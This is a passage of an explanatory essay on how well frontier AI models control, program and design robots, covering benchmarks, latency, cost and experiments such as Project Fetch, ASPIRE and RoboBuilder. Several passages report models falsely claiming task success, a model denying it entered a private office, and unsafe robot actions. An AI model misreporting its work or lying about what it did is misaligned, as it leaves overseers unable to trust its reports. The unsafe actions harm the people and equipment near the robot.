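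Some VLAs express each movement in extra "words" added to their vocabulary, and others use a separate module that produces continuous motion. Either way, the recordings have to teach the network much more than the task, as *VLMs are Native Action Models* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out. Before the network can move a gripper six centimetres forward, it has to learn which way "forward" is, how far six centimetres looks from that camera, and how that particular arm produces the motion. This is one reason a VLA often needs new recordings when someone changes the robot, the camera or the job.

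Copying also has an old weakness, which is that small errors can build up until the attempt fails. If an error takes the robot into a position that no recording covers, its next movement is likely to be worse.

### Naming a target for the gripper

Direct control does without the recordings. The clearest account of how it works comes from Espinola, Zhang and Xiang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Action*, a report from the University of Texas at Dallas. Their robot was a simulated arm with a two-jaw gripper, and one of its tasks was to put a can of alphabet soup and a can of tomato sauce into a basket. Each attempt went like this:

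1. The model received the instruction, a picture from a fixed camera, a picture from a camera on the wrist, and 12 numbers describing the gripper's position, its orientation and the gap between its fingers. Nobody told it where the cans were.
2. It reasoned about the pictures and named a target: a position in metres, an orientation, and whether the gripper should be open or closed. It also had to write a sentence or two about what it saw and why it chose the move.
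3. Ordinary software drew a straight line from the gripper's current position to the target, cut the line into short steps and drove the joints through them at 20 steps a second.
4. The model received new pictures and numbers and chose again. This went on until the simulator registered success, the model stopped, or it reached a limit, such as 80 calls.

The average call produced about eleven steps, which is a little over half a second of movement.

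In this arrangement the model never chooses a joint angle. Software has to work backwards from the place where the gripper should be to the angles that put it there, a calculation that roboticists call inverse kinematics. For a flat arm with only a shoulder and an elbow, school trigonometry is enough. If the upper arm has length a, the forearm has length b, and the target lies x across and y up from the shoulder, the elbow must bend by an angle θ such that

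cos θ = (x² + y² − a² − b²) / (2ab)

Suppose both parts are 30 centimetres long and the target is 30 centimetres across and 30 up. The top line comes to zero, so the elbow bends by 90 degrees. The upper arm can lie flat with the forearm pointing up, or point up with the forearm lying flat, so the software needs a rule for choosing between them. Real arms have six or seven joints and more complicated equations, but engineers have long known how to solve them. That leaves the model to work out where things are and where the gripper should go next, which it is more likely to have learned from pictures and text.

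### Astra's first results

Until shortly before Astra, AI models were bad at controlling robots directly. In July 2026 Anthropic found that frontier models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints themselves. With low-level control of a simulated arm, they finished between 0 and 5.5 percent of full tasks. They could complete real tasks by supervising an already trained controller.

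OpenAI's announcement of Astra included examples of its 3D modelling, such as a circuit board and a car's transmission, and people wondered whether the same spatial ability would work on a robot. Williams describes how an OpenAI robotics employee gave Astra a cheap arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Its fifth painting was a good likeness. In early arm tests, Astra put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. The slot leaves almost no room for error, whereas the block can be a few centimetres off and still land in the bowl.

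*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) was the first large comparison with specialised models. Astra made 50 attempts at each of the 42 simulated tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark and succeeded in 22.5 percent of the 2,100 attempts. DM0.5, the best of the 40 published robot policies on the benchmark's leaderboard, had reached 19.3 percent. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 reached 0.9 percent with the same software connecting the model to the robot arm, so the software can't explain Astra's result.

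RoboDojo sorts its tasks into five groups and averages the groups:

| Success rate (%) | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0 | 2.1 |
| Generalisation | 30.5 | 11.0 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 |
| Long tasks | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 |
| Average | 22.5 | 19.3 |

DM0.5 led in three of the five groups, and without the open-ended tasks it would have led overall, by about 23.7 percent to 20.4. The same split was sharper on individual tasks. Astra arranged number tiles to make the largest possible number in 60 percent of its attempts, while no published policy got above 5 percent. But it built a tower in 2 percent of attempts and never inserted a set of tubes, while the best policies managed 79 and 59 percent. Astra also had the help of a written description of each task and its scoring, which the other policies had not seen.

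A specialised model can also regain the lead after a small amount of training on a job. Yi and colleagues tested a general model with no robot training on six simple jobs with a real arm, such as picking up a cucumber, closing a laptop and folding a towel. They drew the gripper's directions of movement onto the camera image and gave the model a distance reading to help it judge depth. They compared it with VLAs trained on each job, including the well-known π0.5. The general model beat π0.5 on all six jobs when π0.5 had been trained on 10 demonstrations of each. With 50 demonstrations, π0.5 did at least as well on every job, and it folded the towel in 80 percent of its attempts, compared with 33 percent for the general model. The general model mostly failed at harder jobs, such as hanging a cup on a peg.

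Recording 50 demonstrations of a simple job might take an afternoon. That is little work for a factory that does the same job all year, so a VLA looks like the better choice there. But Amodei's prediction covers almost everything, and nobody will record 50 demonstrations of every task. A moderate success rate on tasks the model wasn't prepared for may therefore be better evidence about his prediction than a high success rate on tasks it has practised.

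### On real arms

Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real robot arms. They stopped the tests because it repeatedly issued unsafe movement commands and damaged the equipment, though nobody was hurt.

Other researchers got better results by adding protective software. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026), Leet, Menon and colleagues, mostly from the research group Robocurve, gave nine frontier models control of a real two-armed robot. Their software cut back any movement that went beyond the arms' limits or was too large for one step. The models tried six RoboDojo tasks 20 times each, with at most 40 actions per attempt, and earned credit for partial progress. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 48.4 percent, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5.

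Those scores mostly reflect tasks that the models had partly done when they reached the limit of 40 actions. Leet and colleagues think that more actions would almost certainly have raised completion rates, but they kept the limit because a policy that needs twenty minutes for a small job isn't much use. Every model struggled to stand bottles upright. Only 6 of 180 attempts succeeded with even one bottle, partly because the bottles were almost out of the arms' reach.

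The best score doubled about every 54 days between July and October. This can't go on for long on the same six tasks, because a score of 48 percent can double only once more.

The most impressive results come from Ember-0, a benchmark built by the robotics infrastructure company XDOF. A two-armed robot attempts each of 16 tasks 30 times. The tasks include finding a hidden marker pen, tilting a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl, and moving a potato crisp without crushing it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 percent of its attempts. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 percent, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 量子位.

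With 480 attempts, chance would rarely move the average by more than about five points, so this is a real improvement. The biggest gain was in picking up bread with tongs, from 10 percent to 90. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt. No model had done either before, and all 143 earlier attempts at the T-shirt had failed. Cloth and rope are difficult because they change shape every time the gripper touches them, so the model can't simply plan a grasp and carry it out. XDOF expects the benchmark to become too easy for models soon.

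Results also vary widely with the choice of tasks. Leet and colleagues cite another group's tests in which the original Astra succeeded at least 80 percent of the time in seven of eight set-ups, including some that involved folding towels and throwing things at a target. In those tests Astra could also write and run programs to compute its movements, and it often took tens of minutes. A single success rate for robot control is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the tasks and the time allowed.

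### A simulated humanoid

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, ran a trial with real robot arms in October 2026 and another with a simulated humanoid in November. The company's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten household and light industrial tasks for a virtual Unitree G1, a robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice runs at a task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout.

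GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor had brought. All the models could walk the robot to its goal without disturbing the packages around it.

The models did very badly at housework. Across all 90 attempts, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine. Adults find adding numbers on an abacus harder than putting a shirt in a washing machine, so this is another example of Moravec's paradox, in models that can write the robot's code themselves. The benchmark score also depends heavily on the choice of tasks, so a version with seven kinds of housework and three puzzles would have given a far lower score.

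### Where the attempts go wrong

In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) looked at single actions instead of whole attempts. They collected Astra's attempts from 12 benchmarks, in which it had written down what each action was meant to achieve. They had Astra judge from the images whether each action had achieved its aim and, if not, what kind of failure it was. Astra may be biased when judging its own actions, but its verdicts agreed closely with human labels on the 400 actions they compared.

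Grasping caused the most trouble overall, but in tasks with tight tolerances the main problem was aligning the parts, and in cluttered scenes it was collisions. Astra corrected 58 percent of its failed actions by the end of an attempt, and half of its successful attempts included at least one failed action. This is an advantage over a policy that only copies demonstrations and may not recover from its first mistake. Still, attempts with no failed actions succeeded 75 percent of the time, while those with one or two succeeded only 40 percent of the time. Alignment errors were harder to correct than failed grasps.

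Only 0.2 percent of the failed actions involved the wrong object, category or order. This figure leaves out mistakes in the intention itself, because Du and colleagues compared each action with the model's own stated intention. A model that decided to fetch the wrong bottle and then fetched it would have made no error by this measure. Espinola and colleagues show Claude Opus 5.5 making such a mistake in the soup task. It put a ketchup bottle in the basket, left the soup on the table and reported that it had finished. In their tests, models wrongly reported success in 287 of 1,400 failed attempts.

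Espinola and colleagues tested six models on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tasks that each involve several steps. They ran every model at three levels of reasoning effort, for 1,800 attempts altogether. GPT-6 Astra did best, succeeding in 44 percent of its attempts, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 43 percent. Across all the models, putting two groceries in a basket worked in 50 to 58 percent of attempts. Putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door worked once in 180 attempts. Two tasks that involved setting mugs on plates failed in all 360 attempts.

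The set-up is probably partly to blame. On average, the simulated arm moved only about two-thirds of the distance the model commanded, and between a fifth and a third of the movements covered less than half. The models often noted this shortfall, but that evidently did not mean they could compensate for it. Claude Opus 5 mentioned the problem in 91 percent of its notes on failed attempts, yet its success rate never exceeded 12 percent.

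The lack of touch caused problems in the tests on real robot arms by Leet and colleagues. In one task, the robot had to lift bowls by pinching their thin walls. After a good pinch, the gripper's width sensor gave almost the same reading as when it had closed on nothing, so the only reliable check was to lift and look. The stronger models did this consistently, but the weaker ones often let go of bowls they were already holding. In another task, a gripper squeezed the curved cap of a pen and shot it out of reach. A person would have felt the bowl at once, and would probably have felt the cap start to slip.

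This fits Brooks's argument that cameras miss most of what a hand senses. The knot and the T-shirt count partly against him, since the Ember-0 robot has no touch sensors either and GPT-6.2 Astra managed both tasks with cameras. But it was slow, as was the woman who lit a match with numb fingertips.

### Seconds per decision

A robot arm controlled by a frontier model has to wait while the model reasons before each move. One reported decision took 18.56 seconds. In *MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra took an average of 8.7 seconds to answer short questions about what a robot should do next and whether its last move had worked. A small model answered in 0.28 seconds but picked the right next action only 36 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for Astra. 量子位 reports that the average delay on Ember-0 fell from 15 seconds with GPT-6 Astra to 10.1 seconds with GPT-6.2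 Astra.

Delay mostly makes a tabletop task take longer, but it can make a two-legged robot fall over. Suppose a walking robot needs 50 commands a second. It would need 928 commands during a decision that takes 18.56 seconds, and 505 during one that takes 10.1 seconds. To supply them one at a time, the model would have to make each decision in a fiftieth of a second, about 500 times faster than GPT-6.2 Astra did on Ember-0. If the delay kept falling by a third every two months, as it did between the two Astra models, reaching that speed would take a little over two and a half years, though two models are weak evidence of a trend.

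Engineers already get around this by having a slow model decide what to do and a fast policy do it. Zhang and colleagues mention Helix, a system from the humanoid company Figure, in which a slow vision-language model guides a second network that issues 200 commands a second. A frontier model can also write a program that reacts on its own. Either arrangement may work well for making useful robots, but the fast reactions then come from the policy or the program rather than from the frontier model's reasoning.

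A model's delay between moves would hurt its results more in a kitchen than in simulation. In the LIBERO-10 tests, simulated time passed only while the arm moved, so nothing rolled off the table while the model computed its next move. In tests on real arms by Leet and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon scored highest but was also the slowest, and it sometimes left an arm stretched out for so long that the arm overheated and the attempt ended.

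Researchers disagree about whether this matters in the long run. A doctoral student at ETH Zurich told Williams that one large model might eventually handle both the reasoning and the movement. Another at Princeton thought Astra was too slow to take over robotics and didn't respond well enough to sudden changes. Astra is also far too large to run inside a robot, so a robot would probably still need its own small model in case the internet connection drops.

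### The price of an attempt

At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra cost about $7 per attempt on LIBERO-10. To find the cost of a finished task, divide the cost of an attempt by the success rate:

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

Astra succeeded in 44 percent of attempts at $7.09 each, so a finished task cost about $16. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in only 33 percent, but each attempt cost $1.64, so a finished task cost about $5. These figures are charges for using the models and exclude the cost of the robot.

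Harder tasks on real robot arms cost more. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that ranks robot-control models, puts the top general model at about 30 minutes and $115 for each of the hardest tasks it finished. The model finished only one in ten, so by the formula above, a single attempt cost about $11.50 and took three minutes, and most of the expense came from failures. If it finished nine in ten at the same speed and price per attempt, each success would cost about $13 and take little more than three minutes. Playground forecasts roughly that success rate within a year if the pace of progress since September continues. At the slower pace of the past two years, the model would finish about a quarter of the tasks.

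Using the models is also getting cheaper. In the tests by Leet and colleagues, the lowest cost of completing one stage of a task fell from $2.36 for models released in July to $0.38 for models released in early September. The $0.38 model took more than four minutes per stage, while the fastest model, a version of GPT-6 Astra, took just over one minute and cost $4.51.

### Behaving well in text and in a robot

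A robot that is good enough to use also has to be safe around people, and good behaviour in conversation is weak evidence that it will be. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. In one form of each scenario, the models read a description and answered in text, and in the other they controlled a simulated robot.

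The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but when controlling the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the figures don't estimate how often a household robot would do such things. The comparison between the text and robot versions is more informative because the situations were the same. Misreading a scene could explain many of the failures, and better vision might fix those. But it can't fully explain the failure in the office scenario, where the model gave a false answer about something it at least suspected.

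In an earlier test on real robot arms, Robocurve gave three AI systems five hazardous tasks to see whether they would refuse. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model refusing one task. The total is a little unfair because one of the systems, MolmoAct2, is a specialised robot model, and such models are built to output movements, not objections. But the other two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were frontier models that could refuse in words.

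### What carried over from general training

The autumn's results partly support Amodei's idea that physical skill can come from learning other things. Playground compared the robot ratings of 21 language models with their scores on 13 coding benchmarks and found that models that were better at coding were usually better at controlling robots, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly). Li and colleagues built a system in which a general model with no training for the task moves a simulated arm. When they replaced a small model with GPT-6 Sol and changed nothing else, the system's success rate rose from 67 percent to 83 percent.

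But two of the newest models control robots better than their coding scores predict. GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 382 points above the prediction, and Claude Fable 5.2's is 190 points above. On Playground's scale, an extra d points multiply a model's odds of outscoring a rival by 10^(d/400), so Astra's odds are about nine times what its coding scores predict, and Fable's are about three times. Gemini 4 Carbon had improved a lot at coding, but its robot rating stayed close to what its coding scores predict.

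Playground believes that the leading companies have begun to train their models specifically for robots, but admits that its public results can't identify the cause of the gap. Better spatial reasoning, from 3D modelling for example, might also explain part of it. If Playground is right, the latest models no longer meet the strict definition of direct control, which excludes robot-specific training, and their results are weaker evidence that general ability brings physical skill with it. The results would still be consistent with Amodei's view, since he had named simulated robots among the things a model could practise on. But the more the skill depends on robot data, the more relevant Goldberg's objection that such data is scarce becomes.

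There is much less evidence about hands. The real arms in these tests ended in simple grippers, and when the simulated humanoid used three-fingered hands, it couldn't load a washing machine. The main scores also compare models with one another, not with people, who would presumably finish nearly all of the tabletop tasks within seconds. A fairer test of a model's skill would compare it with a person controlling the same arms and seeing through the same cameras. People are far clumsier when they operate robots remotely than when they use their own hands, so a model that matched the remote operator could still be far clumsier than a person working by hand.

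## How far AI helps to program and design robots

Building robots, which Amodei described to Kamath as a skill, takes several skills that have little in common: connecting a computer to the robot and programming it, producing its control policy, designing its body, and manufacturing it. AI has got much further with some of these than with others, so the strength of Amodei's reason depends on which skill he had in mind.

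Amodei's company, Anthropic, has described a pattern in how AI takes over technical work. AI first helps people, then people help AI, and finally AI does most of the work alone. Anthropic has seen this happen in cybersecurity and believes it is starting in robotics. Its evidence for robotics comes mainly from two experiments with a robot dog.

### Connecting to a robot and programming it

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) measured uplift, which is how much an AI's help improves people's performance. In August 2025 the company randomly split eight of its researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. One team could use Claude, while the other had only the internet. Each team had a day to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with the team's own control program, and finally with nobody steering.

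The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks and the other team finished six. On the tasks that both finished, the Claude team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in the mundane step of connecting a laptop to the robot dog and its sensors. There are several ways to do this, and some of the advice online is wrong. The team without Claude believed some of the wrong advice, discarded the easiest method and still had no connection by lunch, so the organisers eventually gave them a hint.

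Claude didn't help with everything. The team without it was quicker to write a control program and to plot the robot's position. The Claude team wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects, and temporarily abandoned a solution that was nearly finished and only had its coordinates flipped. It also told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser grabbed the robot before it hit the table. By evening the Claude team's robot could find the ball, walk to it and push it around, but couldn't bring it back.

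Before the 2025 experiment, Anthropic had checked whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the tasks alone. It couldn't, and like the team without Claude it got stuck on the connection. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch: Phase two*, tried again with Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the opening prompt and approved the model's commands, but gave no other help. The times below cover the four tasks that both human teams had finished:

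| | Time for four tasks | Code written (lines) |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It could walk the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the start, but it couldn't control the ball well enough to get it there. People using a handheld controller had managed this after some practice. When the ball drifted, they worked out how their last push had caused it and adjusted the next one. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that made the robot fetch the ball on its own, so the robot was capable of it.

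The experiment was small, with two teams working for one day on tasks that Anthropic itself calls practically trivial. The volunteers used Claude every day at work, so losing it probably disoriented them more than it would other people, which would exaggerate the uplift. Opus 4.7 was nearly 38 times faster than the team without Claude, but that team consisted of beginners who spent hours lost. A roboticist who knew this model of robot dog might have connected to it in minutes. The improvement in Claude between the two phases is more convincing than the comparison with people, because a later model quickly completed a task that an earlier one could not. Ilie and colleagues also note that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, which fits Amodei's view that general training produces such skills.

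The dog could already walk when it came out of the box, so Claude only had to tell it where to go. Neither phase tested the low-level control that moves the legs. Similarly, a drone's firmware, the built-in software that sends commands to the motors, keeps the drone level without help from the pilot. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025) compares this firmware to breathing and reflexes, and suggests that AI might not yet have been ready to write it.

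Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* set a harder programming job. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, wanted a small drone to find a particular person in an office from a photograph and follow them. A rescue team could use this ability, but so could a stalker. The company split the job into five parts and reproduced them in software as a benchmark called Drone-Bench. The model has to write code that turns video of the office into a map, works out where the drone is on it, flies the drone from room to room, recognises the person, and keeps them in view. Staff at Andon Labs wrote a solution to each part with the help of coding agents, and a model passes if its solution does at least as well.

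Of the 15 models tested, Claude Fable 5 did best. In its best runs it passed every part except the map, where the leading score was about 47 percent of the baseline. On average over ten runs it passed only three parts. On the real drone it followed a person more closely than Andon Labs' own solution did, but errors in its map sent the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. The tests used a slow drone in one office with few people. An average score can also hide a serious weakness. A model that is better than the staff at recognising and following people can still be useless for the whole job, because the drone first has to reach the right room.

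AI has largely reached the last stage of Anthropic's pattern in programming robots that someone else has built. It works alone on many jobs that it failed at a year earlier, with a person there mostly to plug things in and give permission. Problems with control kept it from completing the beach ball task.

### Writing the control policy

AI's first contribution to control was to write scoring rules. A simulated robot can learn by trial and error if something scores each attempt, and engineers call this score the reward. For a walking robot it might be

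r = v − 0.1e

where v is forward speed and e is the energy used. Training adjusts the policy until the score is high. Rewards are difficult to write, because a robot can score well in ways that nobody wanted. With this one it might learn to throw itself forward and land on its face, since nothing in the formula penalises a fall.

In 2023, Nvidia's Eureka used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model, to write the reward as a program. Eureka trained a policy with that reward in simulation, and GPT-4 used the results to write a better reward. One policy trained this way could spin a pen with a simulated hand. A successor, DrEureka, also proposed how much to vary the simulated physics during training, which *LACE-CRAFT* (2026) lists among the methods for getting policies to work on physical robots. In both systems, the network that learned to move was separate from the language model that wrote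 the reward.

*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Nvidia and several universities in which an AI coding agent writes the program that controls a robot. The system gives the agent ready-made functions for tasks such as finding an object, proposing a grasp and planning a path. The agent combines them into a program, runs it and repairs it.

In one simulated task, a robot had to drive up to a table and pick up a radio. The first program failed. ASPIRE records every function call with its inputs, its result and the camera images from just before and after, so the agent did not have to guess whether the fault lay in seeing, planning or gripping. The record showed that the robot had located the radio correctly but that the path planner had then returned repeated errors. The program was sending the robot to within about 20 centimetres of the table's edge, which the collision-avoidance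 software did not allow. The agent rewrote the program to try several directions of approach, and the robot picked up the radio.

ASPIRE then stores the lesson, and a fresh agent tries the same task with it. If the fix works again, ASPIRE adds it to a library that agents can consult on later tasks. If repeated repairs fail, the system writes several different programs, keeps the best ones and produces new versions of them.

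With Claude Opus 4.6, ASPIRE succeeded in 72 percent of attempts on the main part of LIBERO-Pro, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in which the objects or instructions differ from the usual ones. An earlier coding agent had managed 18 percent and the VLA π0.5 13 percent. With GPT-6 Astra, ASPIRE succeeded in 96 to 99 percent of attempts. It also scored 96 percent on two household tasks and 95 to 100 percent on three difficult tasks that included passing an object from one arm to the other. Claude Opus 5.5 did slightly better, with 99 percent across all 80 LIBERO-Pro tasks and 100 percent on the other two sets. A Chinese news report, 量子位's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026), attributes Opus 5.5's scores to Astra. It also quotes Nvidia's Jim Fan as saying that his team swapped Astra into ASPIRE on the day the model was released and had near-perfect scores overnight.

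The same models do far worse when they control a robot directly. Claude Opus 5 never got above 12 percent that way in the LIBERO-10 tests, but it reached 82 percent on altered versions of those tasks when it wrote programs in ASPIRE. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because ASPIRE supplied functions for finding and grasping objects and let the model practise. But people who use robots will want those advantages too. A finished program also avoids most of the delay of direct control.

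Some of the programs are inventive. In one task, the robot had to put a book under a shelf that was too low for its hand to fit under while holding the book upright. A human operator tilted the book and slid it in. Opus 5.5 wrote a program that knocked the book flat without gripping it and then pushed it under, which worked in 68 percent of attempts. Astra's program rolled the book flat, dropped it and pushed it under, which worked in 22 percent.

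Each program does only one job, but this matters less if programs are cheap. On one group of LIBERO-Pro tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored almost 99 percent, and model use cost about $12 per task. At that price, an AI might write a program for each household chore when somebody needs it, if it has a realistic place to practise.

That condition is much easier to meet in a simulator than in a real kitchen, but Lu and colleagues also tested ASPIRE on a real two-armed robot. With lessons from simulation, an agent lifted a drink can in 19 of 20 attempts, up from 13 without them, and worked a drawer in 11 of 20, up from none. GPT-6 Astra also used the robot to solve a Rubik's Cube, choosing actions as it went and using a standard solver to work out the moves. It had not solved the cube after 51 minutes of its first attempt, but it succeeded in the next two. The time per turn fell from 17 minutes to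 3 as it took notes on what worked. A person had to scramble the cube, give some initial advice and reset the scene between attempts.

The ready-made functions also limit what a program can do. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, removed most of these functions. Their system, RAX, gives the agent images, distance measurements, force readings and a way to command movement, and leaves it to work out the rest by practising. After four practice episodes of plugging in a charger in simulation, the agent's program scored 26 percent on new layouts. A run with eight episodes produced a program that scored 94 percent.

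RAX also provides some of the best evidence on robot hands. In DexJoCo, a benchmark with simulated hands that each have 16 motorised joints, its programs succeeded in 32 percent of attempts after two practice episodes per task and 97 percent after 32 episodes. The best published average was 65 percent. The tasks include the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes two hands. These results weaken the case that jointed hands are beyond today's AI, but less than results from real hands would, because Goldberg says simulators get contact between fingers and objects wrong. On longer household jobs in simulation, RAX met all the goals for loading a car but only 9 percent of those for a task called "getting organized".

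Huang and colleagues also used real robots. One opened an air fryer's drawer and put a banana in the basket, and another tidied a room. After a collision with a cabinet, the agent, without being told to, added a check for clear space before every turn.

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), another Nvidia project, reports the strongest results on physical machines. Coding agents run the research that produces a trained policy. They read the literature, change the training code, test the result on a real robot and keep what works. The robots reached a 99 percent success rate at jobs such as putting pins into four-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie. A run counted as a success if the robot managed the job within eight tries, so it could fail up to seven times first. Repeated tries are acceptable when inserting a pin, but less so when handling a full glass, which could spill on the first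 failure.

The agents could work unattended only after people had helped to set up each job. Agents first built a way to recognise success and put everything back at the start, and people corrected this set-up until it was reliable. Real physics also caused problems that simulation had not. All three coding agents learned to push a T-shaped block into place in a simulator, but two of them failed with a real block.

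In 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude could not yet train a policy for a simulated four-legged robot by itself. AI agents now write good control programs in simulation without help. On real robots, they mostly still need people to tidy up after failed attempts and decide what counts as success. This help is hard to avoid in a home, where someone has to put back whatever the robot knocks over.

### Designing the body

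In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims published a method for designing simulated creatures by imitating evolution. His program generated bodies from blocks joined by hinges, along with the circuits that moved them, and tested them in simulated water or on simulated ground. It then copied the best ones with random changes, tested the copies, and repeated the process for many generations. Some creatures swam like snakes, and others hopped or dragged themselves. *Co-design is powerful and not free* (2025) credits this work with showing how closely a creature's behaviour depends on its shape.

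Sims's creatures existed only in simulation. A few later projects built their evolved designs, including simple structures with motors in 2000 and small clusters of living frog cells in 2020. Evolution is slow because it makes changes at random. In 2023 Sam Kriegman of Northwestern University and colleagues used a simulator that could calculate how each small change to a body would affect how far it walked, so each revision could change the whole body in a useful direction. In 26 seconds on an ordinary computer, the program turned a block that couldn't walk into a body that could. The design had three legs, although nobody had told the program to use legs. The team cast it in silicone, and it walked when they pumped air in and out of it.

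Language models bring knowledge that these methods lack, since they have read about legs. *RoboMoRe* (2025) gives a model the description of a simulated four-legged robot and asks it to choose the dimensions that maximise

fitness = distance walked / material cost

A robot's score is the distance it walks divided by the material it uses, so one that walks 12 metres and uses 3 units scores 4, which beats one that walks 15 metres and uses 5. RoboMorph, another system, replaces the random changes in an evolutionary search with suggestions from a language model. *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (2026) uses a language model earlier, to help write the engineering equations for the problem, so that conventional software can then pick components from a catalogue.

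RoboMoRe's and RoboMorph's designs were tested in simulation. The best physical test so far is *RoboBuilder*, by Nehme, Nam and colleagues at MIT (2026). They gave four coding agents about 3,000 virtual construction-kit parts and some motors, and let them design a few 3D-printed pieces of their own. The agents had to design machines that could cross ten obstacles, such as a ramp, a wall and a rope, each at three levels of difficulty. The researchers then built every design that passed in simulation.

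At first nothing worked. The simulator used public data about the parts, and 15 designs that passed in it failed in all 44 attempts on the real courses. Tyres slipped, frames sagged and gears came apart. Claude Opus 5.5 then asked for measurements and compared videos of the failures with the simulation. One kind of pin turned out to hold less than a fifth of the load that the simulator had assumed. With the simulator corrected, the agents designed machines for all 30 obstacle levels:

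| Difficulty | Solved in simulation | Of those, crossed the real course | Tasks that led to a working machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 77% | 75% |
| Medium | 70% | 68% | 48% |
| Hard | 48% | 42% | 20% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. For the easy and medium obstacles, the agents also watched video of their failures and tried again. One round of this reduced failed designs from 18 to 5.

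The agents' machines include wheels with legs for spokes and a sort of cable car that hangs from the rope. Random and evolutionary search, given the same number of simulations and parts, solved none of the tasks. The agents' advantage seems to come from engineering knowledge they already had, because Opus 5.5, the strongest, succeeded with its first idea in more than half of its runs. The agents did much worse when one machine had to cross all ten easy obstacles, and the best machine crossed only six. The machine had to be tall for the bumps, narrow for the bridge and light for the rope, and none of the agents found a design that met all three requirements. A household robot has to balance many more conflicting requirements.

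The machines also sense nothing. Each one plays back a timed list of motor speeds, so it is closer to a clockwork toy than to a full robot. Like most research on designing body and control together, the project is about getting from one place to another. *Co-design is powerful and not free* describes systematic research on designing body and control together for handling objects as still in its infancy. One of its few examples is a soft gripper whose designers optimised the stiffness of the material together with how it gripped objects. The gripper beat manual designs in simulation and in physical tests.

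Professional engineers draw parts in computer-aided design (CAD) software, and AI has become good at using it. *BenchCAD* (2026) contains 17,900 small programs that each draw an industrial part. Models must write such a program from pictures, edit one, and answer questions about the part. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, Astra scored 95.9 percent on BenchCAD, up from 83.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This could save a lot of time, since *CADBench* (2026) cites estimates that experienced engineers may need weeks to model something like an aerospace part in detail. However, an accurately drawn part may still be poorly designed.

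In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), an AI agent redesigned a magnesium stent, the small mesh tube that holds an artery open. The CAD model had about 1,650 adjustable values, and the agent could run only 15 simulations. It reduced the strain in the metal by a third for $19 in model use. A person still had to set up the simulation, because weaker models accepted faulty set-ups and reported success. The same approach could also apply to robot parts such as a finger joint or a gearbox housing, where engineers also want less strain for the same weight.

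Amodei's argument depends more on better robot hands than on better brackets. None of these design projects produced a motor or a hand with jointed fingers. The MIT agents took their motors from the box, and RAX's agents learned to use hands that people had designed, so Brooks's complaint about robot fingers still stands. In the design of simple mechanisms, people now help AI, mainly by building things and reporting what broke. A hand combines motors, sensors, tendons or gears, and skin in very little space, and the one-machine-for-everything result suggests that current agents would struggle most with that kind of problem.

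### Making and testing the robot

Nehme and colleagues spent an estimated 240 hours assembling, repairing and testing 135 machines, or about an hour and three-quarters each. The agents ran 16,427 simulations in the same project. An agent typically found a design that passed in about ten simulated attempts, and a person then needed about 80 minutes to assemble it. Amdahl's law describes this imbalance, in which design is fast but the work people still do by hand is slow.

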